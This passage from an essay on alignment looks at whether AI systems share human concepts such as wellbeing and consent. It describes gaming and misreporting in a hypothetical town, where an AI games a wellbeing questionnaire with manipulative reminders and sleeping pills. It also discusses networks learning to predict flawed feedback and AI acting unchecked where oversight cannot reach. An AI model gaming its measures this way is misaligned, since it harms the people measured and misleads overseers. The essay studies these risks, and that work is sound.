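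Hacking once contrasted "human kinds" with natural kinds. The philosopher Rachel Cooper objected that the two aren't fundamentally distinct, and Hacking later dropped the term because he thought neither class was clear enough to settle whether they differ. Dogs also change in response to classification, since breeders select puppies that fit a written standard. But unlike people, dogs can't understand how they are classified and choose to change in response.

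The concept of wellbeing seems likely to loop. An AI that scored people's wellbeing, told them their scores and treated people with low scores would fill the roles of the psychiatrist, clinic and talk show in Hacking's story. If it talked with millions of people, the loop might take months instead of a decade.

Freezing the concept to prevent this wouldn't be safe, because it could preserve a serious mistake. For much of the twentieth century, doctors classified homosexuality as an illness, until gay people took back control of how others classified them. An AI that had frozen the medical concept in 1960 would still wrongly classify homosexuality as an illness.

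### When an AI pushes on one sign of wellbeing

A natural latent is natural only for a particular probability distribution over everything the agents observe. Agents can change that distribution by acting.

Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, half of whom are well. The council knows whether each resident answers "fine" on a weekly questionnaire and whether they sleep through the night. Each indicator is right for 98% of well people and 98% of unwell people, and mistakes in one are unrelated to mistakes in the other. Wellbeing is then close to a natural latent. It explains all the correlation between the indicators, and either indicator alone leaves only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about it.

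The council now asks an AI to get as many "fine" answers as possible on a budget of £500. Treating an unwell person costs £50. A cleverly worded reminder costs £1 and gets an unwell person to answer "fine" 90% of the time. The AI can treat ten people or send reminders to all 500 who are unwell, so it sends the reminders.

| | Before the reminders | After the reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who answer "fine" | 50% | 94% |
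| Residents who are well | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those answering "fine" who are well | 98% | 52% |
| Residents whose two indicators agree | 96% | 54% |
| Uncertainty about wellbeing that the answer leaves | 0.14 bits | 0.98 bits |

Before the reminders, the people who were well, the people who said they were fine and the people who slept well were nearly the same group. It hardly mattered which of the three someone meant by a concept they had learned from the town's data. Now 940 people say they are fine, but 450 of them are unwell.

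Wellbeing still explains the correlation between the indicators, and sleep still reveals it, but the questionnaire answers no longer reveal it, so it is no longer redundant. If Alice thinks in terms of wellbeing and Bob only in terms of questionnaire answers, Bob could once reconstruct her concept almost perfectly but can now barely do better than guess. This doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which guaranteed a translation only for the old probabilities.

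Agreement between two indicators is good evidence only while nobody is optimizing for both. Suppose the council notices that its two indicators have stopped agreeing and responds by rewarding the AI for good sleep as well. If the AI then gives the unwell residents sleeping pills that also work 90% of the time, the indicators will agree for 89% of residents, but half the town will still be unwell.

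If treatment had cost £1 and reminders £50 in this example, the AI would have treated people, and "fine" would have remained a good guide to wellbeing. A concept is at risk when its signs are easier to change than the thing it refers to. This seems common for wellbeing and consent and rare for carbon.

### Concepts that depend on the mind using them

Yudkowsky expects concepts like these to be the ones an AI is least likely to share. In his 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he distinguishes concepts by how much they depend on the mind that uses them:

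- Predictive concepts, such as that of an electron, describe the natural world. He expects the smallest mismatch here.
- Concepts of *affordance* describe what an agent can do with things. A chair, for example, is something to sit on, which matters less to a system that never sits. He expects a larger mismatch here.
- Reflective concepts have boundaries that depend on the mind's own workings. He expects the largest mismatch for these.

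Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". People have a feeling of effort, but an AI may have nothing like it. It might instead classify problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them, with no general notion of difficulty. Yudkowsky considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective. Wentworth agrees about many values, since people care about their own emotions and about having some control over their futures. By contrast, a robot that only wanted less blue in the universe would need to think about itself only if it was blue.

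The main reply is that an AI has to predict people, and people's values help explain what they do. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth argues that any model that predicts the world well enough must have human values embedded in it somewhere, because people are part of the world. Lucius Bushnaq, another participant in the 2024 discussion, expects the model to represent these values fairly explicitly, because predicting people as if they pursue goals takes little computation.

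One commenter objected that people often pursue things very different from what they say they value. Bushnaq answered that a good predictor would represent both. It might even represent the values people try and fail to put into words, just as someone predicting students' mistakes in mathematics benefits from knowing the right answer.

This seems a good answer to part of Yudkowsky's worry. A vet can know that dogs fear fireworks without being afraid of fireworks, and an AI could know that people find long proofs hard without finding them hard itself. But knowing what people value is different from caring about it, and Bushnaq sees little reason to expect an AI's own goals to follow the human values it has modeled.

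The prediction argument also works best while there are people to predict. Wentworth gives the extreme case of an AI that simulates the whole world as quantum fields. It could predict exactly which sounds a person would make in reply to a question without using any concept of a person. Another commenter asked why this would matter if the AI could still answer every question about its plans in human terms.

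A third, dxu, replied that it matters once the AI acts with no human overseer present. When an overseer is present, the AI can predict a real person's reaction. Otherwise, whether a person would accept the action is hypothetical, and the AI has to rely on internal stand-ins that matched people's reactions during training. If the AI's concepts are alien, those stand-ins might look nothing like a person, and they could fail much as the questionnaire did, even without any intent to deceive. Another commenter later suggested that someone could always be present, but it is hard to see how anyone could check every action of a system that works much faster than people do.

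### How closely models' judgements match people's

Researchers can compare models with people directly by giving both the same task. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million judgements from models about which of three objects was the odd one out, using a set of 1,854 everyday objects. From these judgements, they worked out 66 dimensions that predicted the models' choices. Most of the dimensions had an obvious meaning, and the dimensions grouped the objects much as people do.

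Language models match human concepts less well in finer comparisons. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared models with data from classic psychology experiments in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models put the items into roughly the right categories but were poor at predicting which members people consider typical. For instance, people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Larger models weren't reliably better, and some small models matched the human categories better than much larger ones.

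Moral concepts such as consent are harder than robins and penguins, and language models' moral judgements differ from people's in a more worrying way. Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans (*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, 2025). When a moral rule conflicted with better consequences, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. A second experiment, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so their advice could reverse when "Should I do it?" became "Should I refrain from doing it?" People didn't show this bias. Cheung and colleagues think it probably comes from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

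Models can agree with each other because they were trained similarly, so their shared preference for "no" need not be a sign of convergence on a moral truth, though it might have looked like one to someone who compared the models only with each other. Agreement among models also isn't a substitute for agreement with people. The models in these studies are now old, so the numbers may have changed, but this point doesn't depend on them.

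Agreement with people is also an imperfect test. A sample of Americans can't represent everyone, and a model that matched their judgements exactly would reproduce their mistakes. The test also measures agreement only on dilemmas that people can understand.

### What the plans need from a shared concept

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* asks what in the real world, if anything, a person's concepts refer to. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. There are no ghosts for an AI to help. Ordinary values raise the same problem, because people care about things they will never observe, such as the happiness of strangers.

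An AI can't avoid the problem by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People would rank a world lower if they saw mass graves in its news, but they wouldn't notice a massacre that no picture showed. The AI might conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions also fails if the actions don't fit people's model of the world. For example, someone from the Middle Ages couldn't have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering.

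Wentworth concludes that an AI seems to face a dilemma. It will make bad predictions if it uses the human model, but the things people value may not be defined in its own model.

Demski, who had raised the problem earlier, suggested that the AI should learn how people themselves would want to revise their concepts. People already make such revisions. For example, someone who stops believing in ghosts might decide that they really cared about respecting the wishes of the dead. Learning from people seems more promising than using a general rule to match one model to another, because a rule can't determine which revision a person would accept. But people would have to judge the revisions, and a persuasive AI could influence their judgements.

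This requires each thing people value to correspond to a pattern the AI can also recognise, or people to have an acceptable way of revising the concept if there is no such pattern. It doesn't require a unique set of abstractions or a fundamental level. As Wentworth points out, people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields.

*Alignment By Default* describes how ordinary training might happen to produce an aligned AI. A network first learns to predict the world and thereby acquires a simple representation of human values. Wentworth gave this a 70% chance. Further training then rewards the network for doing what people seem to want. The feedback is imperfect, but the easiest way for the network to score well might be to use the representation it already has. He gave this second step a 10 to 20% chance if the first succeeds, and the whole path about 10%.

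The second step works only if the feedback is good enough to favour human values but not so good that the network learns to predict the feedback itself. Suppose people make a predictable mistake in 1% of their ratings. A set of 100 ratings would contain about one such mistake, which would look like noise. A set of 100,000 would contain about 1,000, and a network that learned the pattern would score noticeably better than one that pursued what people want. Wentworth says the right amount of feedback may not exist. The human simulator in ARC's vault example poses the same problem, which presumably gets worse as networks become more capable.

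Wentworth later became more confident about part of the first step. He thought there was at least an 85% chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less sure about human values themselves, because values differ so much between cultures. A network trained on records of medieval life would presumably learn medieval values.

Human values may also have several good abstractions even within one culture, such as what people pursue, what they profess and what they would want after careful thought. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* doubts that this is a big obstacle, and guesses that the most natural abstraction is close to whatever underlies the values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. That seems optimistic, because training for prediction favours whichever abstraction best predicts behaviour, including behaviour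 that people regret.

Joe Carlsmith gives a better reason for some optimism in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Current models learn what people mean by "honesty" or "harmlessness" very early, before developers try to shape their goals. Natural selection couldn't tie early humans' motives to a concept of genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks early understanding makes human-like motives more likely.

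This path needs neither a lowest level nor a unique set of abstractions. It works only if training on human data produces a representation of values that is simpler to use than a model of the people giving feedback. That could be true of today's networks but false of later ones.

Retargeting the search is Wentworth's more deliberate plan to point an AI's planning at one of its internal concepts. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he expects that in practice researchers would write the target in the AI's internal language instead of finding it ready-made, and guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". They would probably also have to repeat the procedure during training so that the AI didn't acquire other goals first.

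The plan assumes that the AI has a search process that works for many goals. Readers who discussed the post doubted this, because specialised shortcuts are often much faster than general search. For instance, the chess program Stockfish evaluates positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and much of what makes it strong would be useless if its goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide in a maze wherever the exit is. He also described a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, handled neighbours' complaints and set rules for an online forum, so at least one kind of mind can redirect its planning to very different tasks.

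A retargeted search doesn't require reality to have a fundamental level, and the AI may have any number of other concepts that people lack. But the search needs the closest match to the target concept, because it looks for the easiest way to satisfy whatever it is aimed at. In the town, a search aimed at "fine" would find the reminders. The AI's concept must therefore match the target under the conditions that the search's plans would create, as well as under ordinary ones. Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

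Even if a target works in one model, developers will replace that model. *Alignment By Default* notes that translating a representation of values from one system into its successors would be useful. Researchers have transferred a direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, which suggests that this is sometimes possible. The two models need to overlap only on the concept being transferred. But two models can share a mistake about consent as easily as the concept itself, so researchers would have to compare the new model with people again.

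*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) explains why interpretability is attractive. Learning someone's concepts through conversation works only if they are honest, have a language and already share roughly the same ontology. With animals, people have to guess from behaviour, and it may remain unclear whether a dog has any concept of a human being. Interpretability might avoid both problems, but it might also be too hard, or the idea of reading off an ontology might not make sense.

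### Relying on overlap that could change

The critics who questioned the gas example distinguish two reasons to expect an AI to share human concepts. The first is that capable systems discover the objective structure of the world, which would be a metaphysical guarantee. The second is that current systems learn from human data, which depends on how companies train them. The critics think the evidence supports only the second reason, and that this reason offers much less assurance if training changes.

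They are right that a contingent fact is different from a metaphysical guarantee, but a contingent fact may be enough if developers keep checking that it holds. Engineers can rely on a bridge without a guarantee that it will stand under all possible conditions, as long as they know which loads it can bear and inspect it for cracks. A metaphysical guarantee also wouldn't have helped the town, because the AI would still have sent the reminders even if wellbeing were as objective as temperature.

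In the town, checking would take little effort. If the council carefully interviewed 20 people who had answered "fine", it would expect to find about ten unwell, whereas the old relationship predicted fewer than one. This works only if the interviews can reveal how people really are and nobody rewards the AI for the interview results. Once the AI has a reason to influence the interviews, they become a third indicator for it to manipulate.

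Developers would also need to check again whenever the conditions changed, for example when a new model learned mostly from its own experiments, or when an AI began to act in places where people rarely see the results. Gradual changes in the people themselves would be the hardest to catch. If an AI slowly altered what residents meant by "fine", the interviewers would probably come to use the word the same way, and the checks would keep finding no problem.
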